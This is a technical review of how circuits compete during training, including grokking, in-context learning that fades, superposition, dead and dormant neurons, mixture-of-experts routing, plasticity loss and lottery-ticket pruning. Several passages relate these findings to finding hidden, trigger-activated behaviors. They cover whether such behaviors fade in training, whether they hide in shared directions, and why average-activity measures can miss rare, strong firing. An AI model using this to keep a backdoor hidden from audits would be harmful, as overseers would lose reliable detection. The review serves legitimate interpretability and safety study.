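Circuits that help on every example have an advantage over those that help on only a few. In *Easing Optimization Paths*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) trained a small transformer to add the first five numbers in a sequence and ignore the rest. Early updates sometimes strengthened attention to the irrelevant numbers, probably because those numbers helped the network memorize a particular batch. Over many batches this attention rose and fell, while attention to the five relevant numbers grew more steadily and eventually dominated.

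### Circuit efficiency and the reversal it predicts

This still doesn't explain why a network that already fits its training data would replace one solution with another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general solution is cheaper. They call a circuit efficient if it produces confident outputs from small weights. With weight decay, training minimizes roughly

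total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α is the strength of weight decay. Suppose a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit give equally confident answers, but the squared weights add up to 900 in the first and 400 in the second. Replacing the first with the second lowers the loss by 250α without changing a single training prediction. The memorizing circuit dominates early only because the network learns it faster.

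To reach a given level of confidence, a memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, because it has to store each extra example. A circuit that has learned a general rule doesn't need larger weights, because the same rule covers the new examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed both points with networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They obtained pure memorization by training on random labels, which follow no rule.

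Memorizing should therefore incur a smaller weight penalty than generalizing when the dataset is small enough. From this they predicted a reversal that nobody had reported, which they named "ungrokking". They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and then continued training on a small subset. Although every remaining example still fit the general rule, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100 percent to nearly zero when the subset was below a certain size. Changing the strength of weight decay, α, did not move this threshold, which the theory also predicts because α multiplies the penalty for both circuits.

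Training can therefore destroy a solution even when no example contradicts it. The solution survives only if it helps enough on the training data to justify the weights it uses. A hidden behavior should then fade once its triggers disappear from training, provided it has weights of its own. If it shares weights with useful circuits, training will maintain those weights anyway, and the argument is much weaker. Behavior that developers want to keep may fade for the same reason, since further training on narrow data may no longer support a general skill or rule.

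Existing solutions do have some advantage, since in this task it took less data to keep a solution than to learn it. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached roughly 70 percent accuracy on new ones. Networks that had already learned the general rule could keep that accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums.

Circuit efficiency is only part of the explanation, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits. In a simplified version of their theory with two circuits, the less efficient one either disappears completely or keeps a small but lasting strength, depending on how quickly outputs grow with weights.

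### In-context learning: what remains of a losing circuit

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task that a transformer could solve either this way or from memory. Each input contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead. Test inputs with new labels showed which strategy the network used, because it could not have memorized those labels.

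In-context learning appeared first and later faded, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. A developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the ability disappearing.

The two strategies seemed to compete for space. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks. Extra width consistently helped networks that could only memorize, but not networks that could only learn in context, so the slower fading probably came from less competition. Weight decay also slowed or stopped the fading when applied to the layers that probably store memorized labels, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Varma and colleagues suggest that in-context learning is the more efficient circuit,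 which would explain why weight decay favors it.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the circuits in a smaller transformer with two layers of attention heads, which move information between tokens. During in-context learning, heads in the first layer copy information about each image to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer use this information to find the label that follows the matching image and copy it to the output.

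A hybrid strategy replaced this one. The network still copied a label from the input, but it chose which label from memory, regardless of the image next to it. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, while heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own token instead. Earlier snapshots of the network behaved almost as before when the researchers gave them the final second layer. Freezing the first layer at some point in training stopped the network's behavior from changing further.

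So training overwrote one half of the losing circuit and kept the other, because the winner used it too. A small formula reproduces this. In-context learning depends on three lists of numbers, a, b and c, and the hybrid depends on d, b and c. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two strategies, training minimizes

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

Either strategy can lower the first term, but when μ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring it to zero. The second term penalizes keeping both a and d, and α now sets the strength of this competition. Because d has 160 entries and a has only 20, d takes longer to learn. In simulations, a grows first and then returns to zero as d replaces it, while b and c remain in use.

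The surviving half makes the old strategy easier to relearn. New networks struggled with data that only in-context learning could solve, but learned quickly if they received the final second layer from the original run. Singh and colleagues also trained networks on data that only the hybrid could solve, but second layers from these networks helped only if they came from a middle period, after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. Later ones had probably become too specialized. Once the hybrid had fully formed, these networks did not develop in-context learning when switched to data that allowed both strategies.

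Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences into the original run, the network contained both strategies. Both gave the right answer on ordinary inputs, so only special tests, such as swapping the two labels in the input, showed which was dominant.

Changing the data can also change which solution survives. When the matching image in the input was identical to the final one, in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer transformer. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues) also traces the rise and disappearance of in-context learning to properties of the data, using a simplified model with a gate that chooses between in-context and in-weight prediction.

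### Features that get their own dimension, share one or go missing

Features with entirely different jobs can compete as well, because they need space in the same activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues explored this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

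Each feature is zero on most inputs, and its importance is how heavily errors in it count toward the loss. After training, a feature may have its own dimension, share one with other features or be missing.

The smallest version has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. This last solution works perfectly unless both features are active at once, in which case they partly cancel.

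The costs are easy to calculate if there is no bias and active features take values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the features are active, and I₁ and I₂ their importance. Leaving out the second feature costs I₂p₂/3 on average. Sharing costs (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂/6. Sharing is therefore better than leaving out the second feature when

p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂).

If the features are equally important, this holds whenever the first feature is sometimes inactive. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it holds only when the first is active on fewer than about 18 percent of inputs.

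In this idealized case, the second feature's rarity, p₂, drops out of the condition, so rarity alone is no reason to leave a feature out. Being rare reduces how often the feature interferes as well as how often it helps. The condition depends on how often the feature's partner is active and how heavily the feature's own errors are penalized.

In real training, slow learning and weight decay can still keep a network from storing a very rare feature, even when storing it would reduce the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such calculations describe the best arrangement, which training may not reach. Starting weights and regularization can also make one neuron respond to several features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

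Crowding has a similar effect in larger versions of the model. As features become rarer, the network packs more of them into nearly perpendicular directions, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a "partial" phase in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together adds less error.

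Whether large models work this way is now disputed. If they do, a feature for a rare trigger would probably share its directions with other features, so removing idle neurons would not remove it.

Neurons can also divide the work so that each is inactive on some of the data. *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) trained networks to sort 30 noisy patterns into two classes. Within a neuron, training increased the weighted sums for the patterns of one class that already produced the largest sums, and decreased them for other patterns of that class. The random starting weights determined which patterns produced the largest sums in each neuron, so different neurons specialized in different patterns.

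This division of labor needed several hidden neurons, a nonlinear activation function and enough noise. If any one of these was missing, neurons separated the two classes but ignored the patterns within them, and accuracy was only about 80 percent. Peiffer and colleagues think that noisy, hard examples drive the division, because they make up most of the error once the network gets the easy ones right. The patterns that activate a ReLU neuron least also have the least influence on its weights, so its response to them falls further behind its response to the others.

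### From toy tasks to language models

Small-network experiments can show that a mechanism exists and, where researchers intervene, what causes it, but not how common it is in large models. A language model learns thousands of overlapping skills. Varma and colleagues expect its circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, without the clean split between memorizing and generalizing that produces a sudden jump.

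The small networks also erase unused weights unusually fast. A weight with no gradient halves about every 140 steps at the settings Ding and colleagues used, about every 700 at the usual settings of Varma and colleagues, and about every 23,000 at the typical language-model settings in the earlier example. Losing solutions could therefore last much longer in a language model.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 percent of the model's performance on a simple task. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary".

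Individual heads gained and lost roles even when performance was stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head predicted the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. It lost this role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it up. Larger models generally had more stable circuits.

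The method for completing the sentence about John and Mary hardly changed. Some heads identify the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. Once the circuit had formed, these main steps remained important at every checkpoint tested. A solution can therefore survive while the heads that carry it out change, so a map of those heads may be out of date after more training even if the behavior is the same.

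Tigges and colleagues studied simple tasks in one family of models, and only during pretraining. They did not work out how one head takes over from another, so their results don't show whether the old head keeps some of its former ability.

Switching off a head would not necessarily reveal such a leftover ability. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads push the model away from the correct name. When the researchers ablated the heads that copy that name, these opposing heads became weaker, which partly compensated for the loss. A small effect from ablation can therefore mean either that the unit does little or that other parts of the network compensated for its absence.

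## Counts: how many units in trained networks are dead, dormant or rarely used

Researchers have counted inactive units in networks ranging from small game-playing agents to large language models, and have found anywhere from almost none to more than 95 percent of a layer. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as inactive and which inputs they used.

### How a ReLU neuron dies

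A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on every training input receives no gradient, so it keeps outputting 0. Some neurons start this way, and others become this way during training.

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) connects this to the offset, which is the distance from zero to the center of a layer's inputs, divided by how widely the inputs spread around that center. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of possible inputs in two and is on for one side and off for the other. If the inputs form a tight group far from zero, a randomly placed boundary usually misses the group, so the neuron is either on for every input or off for every input.

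With random weights and no bias, a neuron's average weighted sum lies about one offset away from zero, measured in standard deviations of that sum. Norton found a typical offset of 27.5 in the output of a random encoder processing screens from the video game Pong. For a rough estimate, we assume that the sums follow a bell curve and ignore values beyond three standard deviations. At this offset, only about 9 percent of neurons then switch between on and off, while about 46 percent are always on and about 46 percent are dead before training begins. At an offset of 0.9, which Norton measured in the language model GPT-2, nearly all neurons switch.

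Large training steps can kill neurons too. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, but these changes add up in a neuron with many inputs. With 3,136 inputs of about 1 each and a learning rate of 0.0001, one step can move the neuron's weighted sum by about 0.31. A neuron whose sum was only slightly positive may then be off for every example. Norton's evidence is weaker for this cause than for the offset.

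To test the offset, Norton subtracted the average Pong screen from every screen, leaving the game and the encoder unchanged. The number of live neurons in the next layer rose from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. Every agent reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, whereas none had done so in 50 million steps without the subtraction.

A network with few live neurons can still perform well. In Norton's earlier experiments, agents with only 3 to 8 live neurons eventually played Pong at an expert level. In Breakout, a much lower learning rate kept more neurons alive, but the agents scored worse. After these tests, Norton withdrew an earlier conclusion that the number of live neurons measures a game's complexity.

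### Measuring inactivity when nothing is exactly zero

Smooth activation functions make "dead" harder to define. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model once with a ReLU gate and once with SiLU, the smoothed gate used in SwiGLU. On a given token, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer were nonzero with ReLU, compared with all 5,632 with SiLU. The two models predicted text almost equally well, so the difference reflects the activation function more than how much of each network was useful.

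Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare each neuron with the rest of its layer instead. For neuron i in a layer of H neurons, the dormancy score is

s_i = mean|h_i| / [(1/H) × Σ_k mean|h_k|],

where h_i is the neuron's output and each mean covers a sample of inputs. The scores in a layer average 1. A neuron counts as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

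Suppose four neurons have mean activities of 1.2, 0.76, 0.036 and 0.004. The layer's average is 0.5, so their scores are 2.4, 1.52, 0.072 and 0.008. With τ = 0, no neuron is dormant. With τ = 0.01, the fourth is dormant, and with τ = 0.1, the third is too. Researchers have used all three thresholds.

Because the score is an average, it can conceal rare, strong activity, which is a weakness for anyone looking for hidden behavior. The fourth neuron would get the same score whether it output 0.004 on every input or 40 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest.

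A neuron can also become dormant while its own activity stays the same. If only the first neuron's mean activity changes, rising from 1.2 to 30, the layer's average rises to 7.7 and the second neuron's score falls from 1.52 to 0.099. Three of the four neurons are then dormant at τ = 0.1.

### How the sample changes the count

A neuron that fires on a fraction p of tokens has a probability of about e^(−pn) of never firing in n independent tokens. The table extends the earlier example of a neuron that fires once in ten million tokens, and its last column applies the 3/n rule of thumb. The first three sample sizes come from studies discussed below.

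| Tokens in the sample | Chance that the neuron looks dead | Firing rate still plausible for any silent neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | 95% | Up to 1 in 175,000 |
| About 1 million | 90% | Up to 1 in 350,000 |
| 20 million | 14% | Up to 1 in 6.7 million |
| 100 million | 0.005% | Up to 1 in 33 million |

Over a trillion tokens of training, the same neuron would fire about 100,000 times, so it could receive plenty of training signal and still look dead in a sample of a million tokens. Real samples are also less informative than the formula assumes, because rare words cluster in particular documents.

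Researchers who train sparse autoencoders face the same problem when they count dead latents, because rare features often look dead in a single batch. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore counts over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens.

A larger sample doesn't help if it lacks the inputs that activate a neuron. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a neuron can be inactive on one set of inputs and active on another. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

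### Counts in language models

The best-known count comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023). They ran OPT, an older family of ReLU language models from Meta, on more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, legal texts, medical abstracts and code. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 percent of neurons never activated. Larger models had more dead neurons, but only in the first half of the network. Nearly all neurons in the second half activated at some point.

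Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, found the opposite trend in image networks, where neurons closer to the output were less likely to activate. Where inactive neurons occur therefore seems to depend on the type of network.

Voita and colleagues acknowledged that their dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. This is plausible because 5,351 of the live neurons in the largest model each detected a few specific tokens, such as variants of the word "weather". A neuron that detects a token missing from the sample would have looked dead. Nobody has established how many of the silent neurons are such detectors.

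Cetin and colleagues deliberately increased the number of inactive neurons, because a network with more zeros runs faster on suitable software. They added a penalty on the average size of the activations to the training loss. At their recommended setting, more than 30 percent of neurons were dead on average across layers, meaning that they stayed at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Most of these neurons became inactive within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps.

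They also tried to revive dead neurons by replacing a tenth of each silent neuron's gate weights with random noise after every training step. This nearly eliminated dead neurons, but the loss barely changed, from 2.297 to 2.298, and average accuracy on seven reasoning tests rose from 46.2 to 46.6 percent. At this length of training, the extra neurons apparently did little to improve the model.

Muon, the optimizer that strengthens weak directions in the gradient, can leave some neurons learning much more slowly than others, even without such a penalty. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) explains that Muon equalizes the directions in a layer's update but not the updates to individual neurons. For example, a layer with two inputs and four neurons might have the gradients (5, 0), (0, 1), (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.01). Muon removes the fivefold difference between the two directions, so the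 updates become roughly (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). The last two neurons still change a hundred times more slowly than the first two. Because they contribute little, they keep receiving small gradients and fall further behind.

This happens only in layers with more neurons than inputs, such as the ordinary feed-forward layers of most language models. Dewulf and colleagues checked two released models that other groups had trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its activity was below 5 percent of the layer's median and its Muon update would have been less than about a tenth of the typical size. In Rnj-1, about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, 28.6 percent of first-layer neurons were dead.

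More than 99 percent of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were also dead on the others, which covered web text, code and mathematics, so these neurons were not specialists in one of those subjects. Some could still respond to a very specific phrase that none of the datasets contained. Dewulf and colleagues also caution that they examined finished models, where a neuron that has stopped changing may simply have finished learning.

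The highest share comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), which studied models trained on one language after another. Over 95 percent of the units in one layer became dormant in a model with 53 million non-embedding parameters, as did nearly 80 percent in one layer of a 106-million-parameter model. The models use GeLU, another smooth activation function, so "dormant" here means a score of 0.01 or less.

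By that definition, the remaining 5 percent of neurons in the first layer produced at least 99 percent of the layer's total activity. But the sample consisted of 524,288 tokens of Vietnamese, which the main training left out. Some of the dormant neurons may have been active on the eight languages that the models learned.

| Model | What counted as inactive | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B (Voita and colleagues) | Always zero | Over 20 million varied tokens | Over 70% of some early layers |
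| 1.5B model with activation penalty (Cetin and colleagues) | Zero for one training step | About 1 million tokens of web text | Over 30% on average |
| Rnj-1 (Dewulf and colleagues) | Low activity and small updates | Web text, code and math | About 1% of all neurons |
| Laguna-XS.2 (Dewulf and colleagues) | Low activity and small updates | Web text, code and math | 28.6% of the first layer |
| 53M model (Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues) | Dormancy score of 0.01 or less | 524,288 tokens of Vietnamese | Over 95% of one layer |
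| 106M model (Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues) | Dormancy score of 0.01 or less | 524,288 tokens of Vietnamese | Nearly 80% of one layer |

Only the first two rows count neurons that were exactly zero. The other rows use different definitions, so ranking these models by wasted capacity would mostly reflect those differences.

### Plasticity loss

Much of the interest in dormant neurons comes from research on plasticity loss, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. This differs from forgetting, in which the network loses what it already learned.

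Sokar and colleagues studied dormant neurons in agents that learn Atari games. The share of neurons with no activity rose steadily during training, and neurons that became dormant mostly stayed that way. The likely cause was that an agent's training targets depend on its own estimates, so they shift as those estimates change. When the team trained an image classifier, the share of dormant neurons fell if the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time the labels were reshuffled.

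The researchers also deleted dormant neurons during training, and the agents' scores did not change. This is fairly good evidence that the neurons contributed nothing to the agents' play, but it doesn't show what they would have done on screens the game never produces.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for plasticity loss in language models. They trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, and smaller models did so earlier. The number of language turns before the decline began was roughly

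T = 0.000013 × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Three small models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) does find that the problem is milder when tasks change gradually.

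Dormancy doesn't explain the pattern of plasticity loss across these models. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than the 53- and 106-million-parameter models, and its learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though its share of dormant neurons did not rise. Average weight size and attention-head behavior didn't consistently track the decline either.

Earlier studies disagree about how much dormancy matters. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found that preventing units from dying considerably reduced plasticity loss, which suggests that dead units are one cause. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) found a correlation of −0.51 between the share of dead units and final accuracy, so that share accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

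*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several proposed causes of plasticity loss, including inactive units and large weights. Each was associated with more plasticity in some sets of tasks and less in others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also found that no existing explanation held in every setting.

A network can lose plasticity even when all its neurons are active. Many networks normalize the values inside a layer, which cancels out their overall size. Doubling the weights before such a step leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so learning slows as the weights grow. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) treats weight growth and dying units as independent causes of plasticity loss. *SingularClip* (2026) adds another cause, outdated optimizer statistics, which can push weights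 in a direction that suited an earlier task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer before each language, so outdated statistics can't explain their results.

These experiments measure how well networks learn something new, not whether a dormant neuron still holds an old response, which matters more for hidden behavior.

### Few neurons per token, but different ones each time

A network can use few neurons on each token without having any dead ones. In a layer of 1,000 neurons where each is active on a random 7 percent of tokens, about 93 percent are inactive on a typical token, but every neuron will almost certainly have fired after a few hundred tokens. A layer with 930 dead neurons and 70 that are always active would also be 93 percent inactive on each token.

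*BitSparse* (2026) found that, on average, 92.7 percent of the feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model that uses a squared version of ReLU. In a small model trained from scratch, the share rose quickly from about 50 to 82 percent. Neither figure measures how many neurons, if any, were always zero.

Tigges and colleagues went further and removed activations that were weak but not zero. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. Those 8 experts contain 4,096 neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of their activations on each pass, which left 320 neurons, raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. The layer's 256 experts have 131,072 neurons, so after the removal each token used about 0.24 percent of them.

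Each layer also has an expert that processes every token, which that test left intact. In a reply, inneratom-ai included these experts and ranked all active neurons together. The model then needed 12 percent of its active neurons to keep the loss within the same limit.

Larger Gemma 3 models need a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a larger number of them. The same was true of the three other families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers) that the reply covered. The number of neurons needed per token rose with model size from about 31,000 to 187,000 in Qwen3, from 45,000 to 105,000 in OLMo and from 121,000 to 170,000 in Granite.

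The removed activations may still be useful even though their average effect is small. A 2.9 percent increase in loss could come from small increases on all tokens or large ones on a few, and a rare behavior could disappear without noticeably changing the average.

At the opposite extreme, a few units can be indispensable. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model fail. They define neurons more broadly than this report does, including the values that a feed-forward layer outputs. Switching off seven such values in Llama-3.3-70B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts their text, to 3.9 million from 5.4. Switching off three was enough to make several other models fail.

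### Experts that the router ignores

In mixture-of-experts models, winner-take-all dynamics are called router collapse. If the router sends slightly more tokens to one expert early in training, that expert learns more and becomes more useful, so the router sends it even more tokens. The other experts receive few tokens and little training.

Developers counteract this with load balancing, which has much the same purpose as DeSieno's conscience mechanism of 1988. A common version, used in Google's Switch Transformer, adds a penalty proportional to

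N × Σ_i f_i P_i,

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and perfectly even use, the sum is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert receives every token with probability 1, it is 4. Training therefore lowers the router's preference for overused experts.

Collapse also has to be measured over the whole dataset rather than on single tokens. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) defines a usage score that is 0 when one expert gets all the weight and 1 when all experts share it equally. With four experts, a 50–50 split between two of them scores one third. If each token goes to a single expert but different tokens go to different experts, the score is 0 for every token but can still be 1 overall, so only a low overall score indicates collapse.

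Load balancing seems to work well in recent models. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded the router's choices in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code. In a typical layer, all 256 experts received some tokens, and no layer had more than one unused expert. In a model eleven times larger, a typical layer had one unused expert out of 512. *HodgeCover* (2026) also reports occasional experts in Qwen models that received no tokens from a sample.

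Use was far from equal, though. Chen and Yao report Gini coefficients of 0.58 on Wikipedia text and 0.49 on code, where 0 means all experts are used equally and a value close to 1 means one expert does everything. They call this well balanced. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) measured 0.43 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on math problems and calls it "winner-take-most", although 0.43 indicates more even use than either of Chen and Yao's figures.

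Whether a unit counts as dormant or rarely used depends heavily on the text used to measure it. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the less-used half of the experts handled 11 percent of the routing on Wikipedia text but 62 percent on code. A developer who tested the model only on encyclopedia articles would barely exercise the experts that handle most of the routing on code.

Some experts may have small weights because their inputs are rare. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) ranked the experts in the first layer of the model OLMoE by the size of the weights in each expert's largest neuron, and compared the bottom three with the top three. The bottom three responded to less frequent tokens such as "Ireland", and the top three to common words such as "the" and "this". This suggests that training can push responses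 to rare inputs into weaker parts of a network, although six experts in one layer are weak evidence, and "Ireland" is not an especially unusual trigger.

How often the router picks an expert also does not reliably predict how much the model needs it, as *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* found by removing experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

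## Pruning: lottery tickets and what the removed weights were doing

Counting activity shows which parts of a network are idle. Pruning tests whether the network needs them by removing weights or whole units and measuring what changes. Engineers can often remove 90 percent of a trained network's weights, usually the smallest ones, without losing accuracy if they then train the remaining weights further. This raises the questions of why training needs so many weights if the finished network needs so few, and what the removed weights were doing.

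### Finding a winning ticket

Networks that start with few connections usually learn more slowly and end up less accurate than large networks pruned after training. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found small networks that escape this rule. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give a large network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
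3. Remove the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Rewind the remaining weights, which means resetting them to their saved starting values.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller network, and repeat until it is as small as required.

The small network is a winning ticket if, trained alone, it reaches the full network's accuracy in no more steps than the full network took.

Each round typically removes 20 percent of the remaining weights, so n rounds leave a fraction of 0.8ⁿ. Ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 percent. The smallest network that Frankle and Carbin tested, which classifies handwritten digits, has 266,000 weights, so ten rounds would leave it with about 29,000.

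| Rounds | Weights left | Result for the digit network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | Learns faster than the full network and is more accurate |
| 7 | 21% | Reaches its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network |
| 9 | 13% | Accuracy peaks, more than 0.3 points above the full network's |
| 10 | 11% | Accuracy is falling but still above the full network's |
| 15 | 3.5% | Speed and accuracy are back to the full network's level |

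A control experiment kept the winning tickets' connections but gave them new random weights. These control networks learned more slowly with each round of pruning. Their accuracy fell below the full network's when about 21 percent of the weights remained, while the winning tickets' accuracy stayed at or above it until about 3 percent remained. At 21 percent, the tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 times faster than the control networks. The tickets' performance therefore depends on their starting weights as well as their pattern of connections.

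Frankle and Carbin found similar results with three small image networks on CIFAR-10. The best tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were over 3 percentage points more accurate. The tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so their advantage was not simply that they started close to their final values.

A pruned network needs particular starting weights only when it is barely large enough for its task. Another group had found that VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, could lose up to 80 percent of them and still train to full accuracy from fresh random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but they also found that their tickets kept working with as little as 1.5 percent of the weights, while fresh random values gave much lower accuracy at that size.

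### Three claims with one name

People use the phrase "lottery ticket hypothesis" for three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A large network contains a small subnetwork that can train alone to full accuracy | Found at the start of training in small networks, and slightly later in larger ones |
| Training a large network works by finding and strengthening such a subnetwork | A conjecture, with partial support from theory and small experiments |
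| A large random network contains a subnetwork that already does the task without training | A mathematical proof, plus experiments on images and translation |

Frankle and Carbin proposed the claim about how training works but did not test it. Their procedure can't settle it, because keeping the weights that ended up largest shows only which weights training strengthened. The full network might still have needed the others during training. In Pinson's account, better-aligned neurons grow faster, which explains how selection could happen in a network with one hidden layer.

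### Larger networks need a head start

The original procedure fails on larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) applied it to ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The pruned network reached 73.7 percent accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. That was barely better than the same connections trained from new random weights (73.4 percent) or a randomly pruned network (73.1 percent).

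The pruned network matched the full network when researchers rewound its weights to about 5.5 percent of the way through training instead of to the start.

To find out why, they measured how much chance still affects the outcome at a given point in training. They made two copies of a network and trained both to the end, with the examples in a different order and different random changes to the images. Then they mixed the two sets of final weights:

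mixed weights = α × (weights of copy 1) + (1 − α) × (weights of copy 2).

If the error stays low as α goes from 0 to 1, the copies have linear mode connectivity, meaning that a straight path of good solutions connects them. The team counted the error as low if it rose by less than 2 percentage points.

When the copies separated at the start, only the smallest network passed. Some mixtures of the other networks' copies did no better than random guessing, so the noise of training was enough to send those copies to different solutions. ResNet-20, a small image network, passed when its copies separated after 3 percent of training, and ResNet-50 passed when they separated after 20 percent. The pruned versions passed even when their copies separated earlier, after 0.8 and 5.5 percent. At the extreme pruning levels tested, pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they also passed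 this test.

In larger networks, then, both the starting weights and chance events early in training affect which solution wins. This fits the modular addition experiments, in which a circle's initial signal and its first few training steps both helped predict whether it survived.

The original claim has narrowed accordingly. Frankle's thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (the same title as the paper), says that typical image networks contain such subnetworks "from an early point in training". *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) notes that nobody has shown that they exist in general at the very start. Finding them also takes a lot of compute, because the standard method trains the whole network many times. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) says that finding an efficient method that gives the best accuracy is still an open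 problem.

### Signs matter more than sizes

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested what makes a ticket's starting weights special by replacing them with new random values, with the old values in shuffled order, or with a single constant that was positive for some weights and negative for others. All three versions trained worse than the original ticket. All three improved when each new value had the same sign as the weight it replaced, and the constant then did about as well as the original weights.

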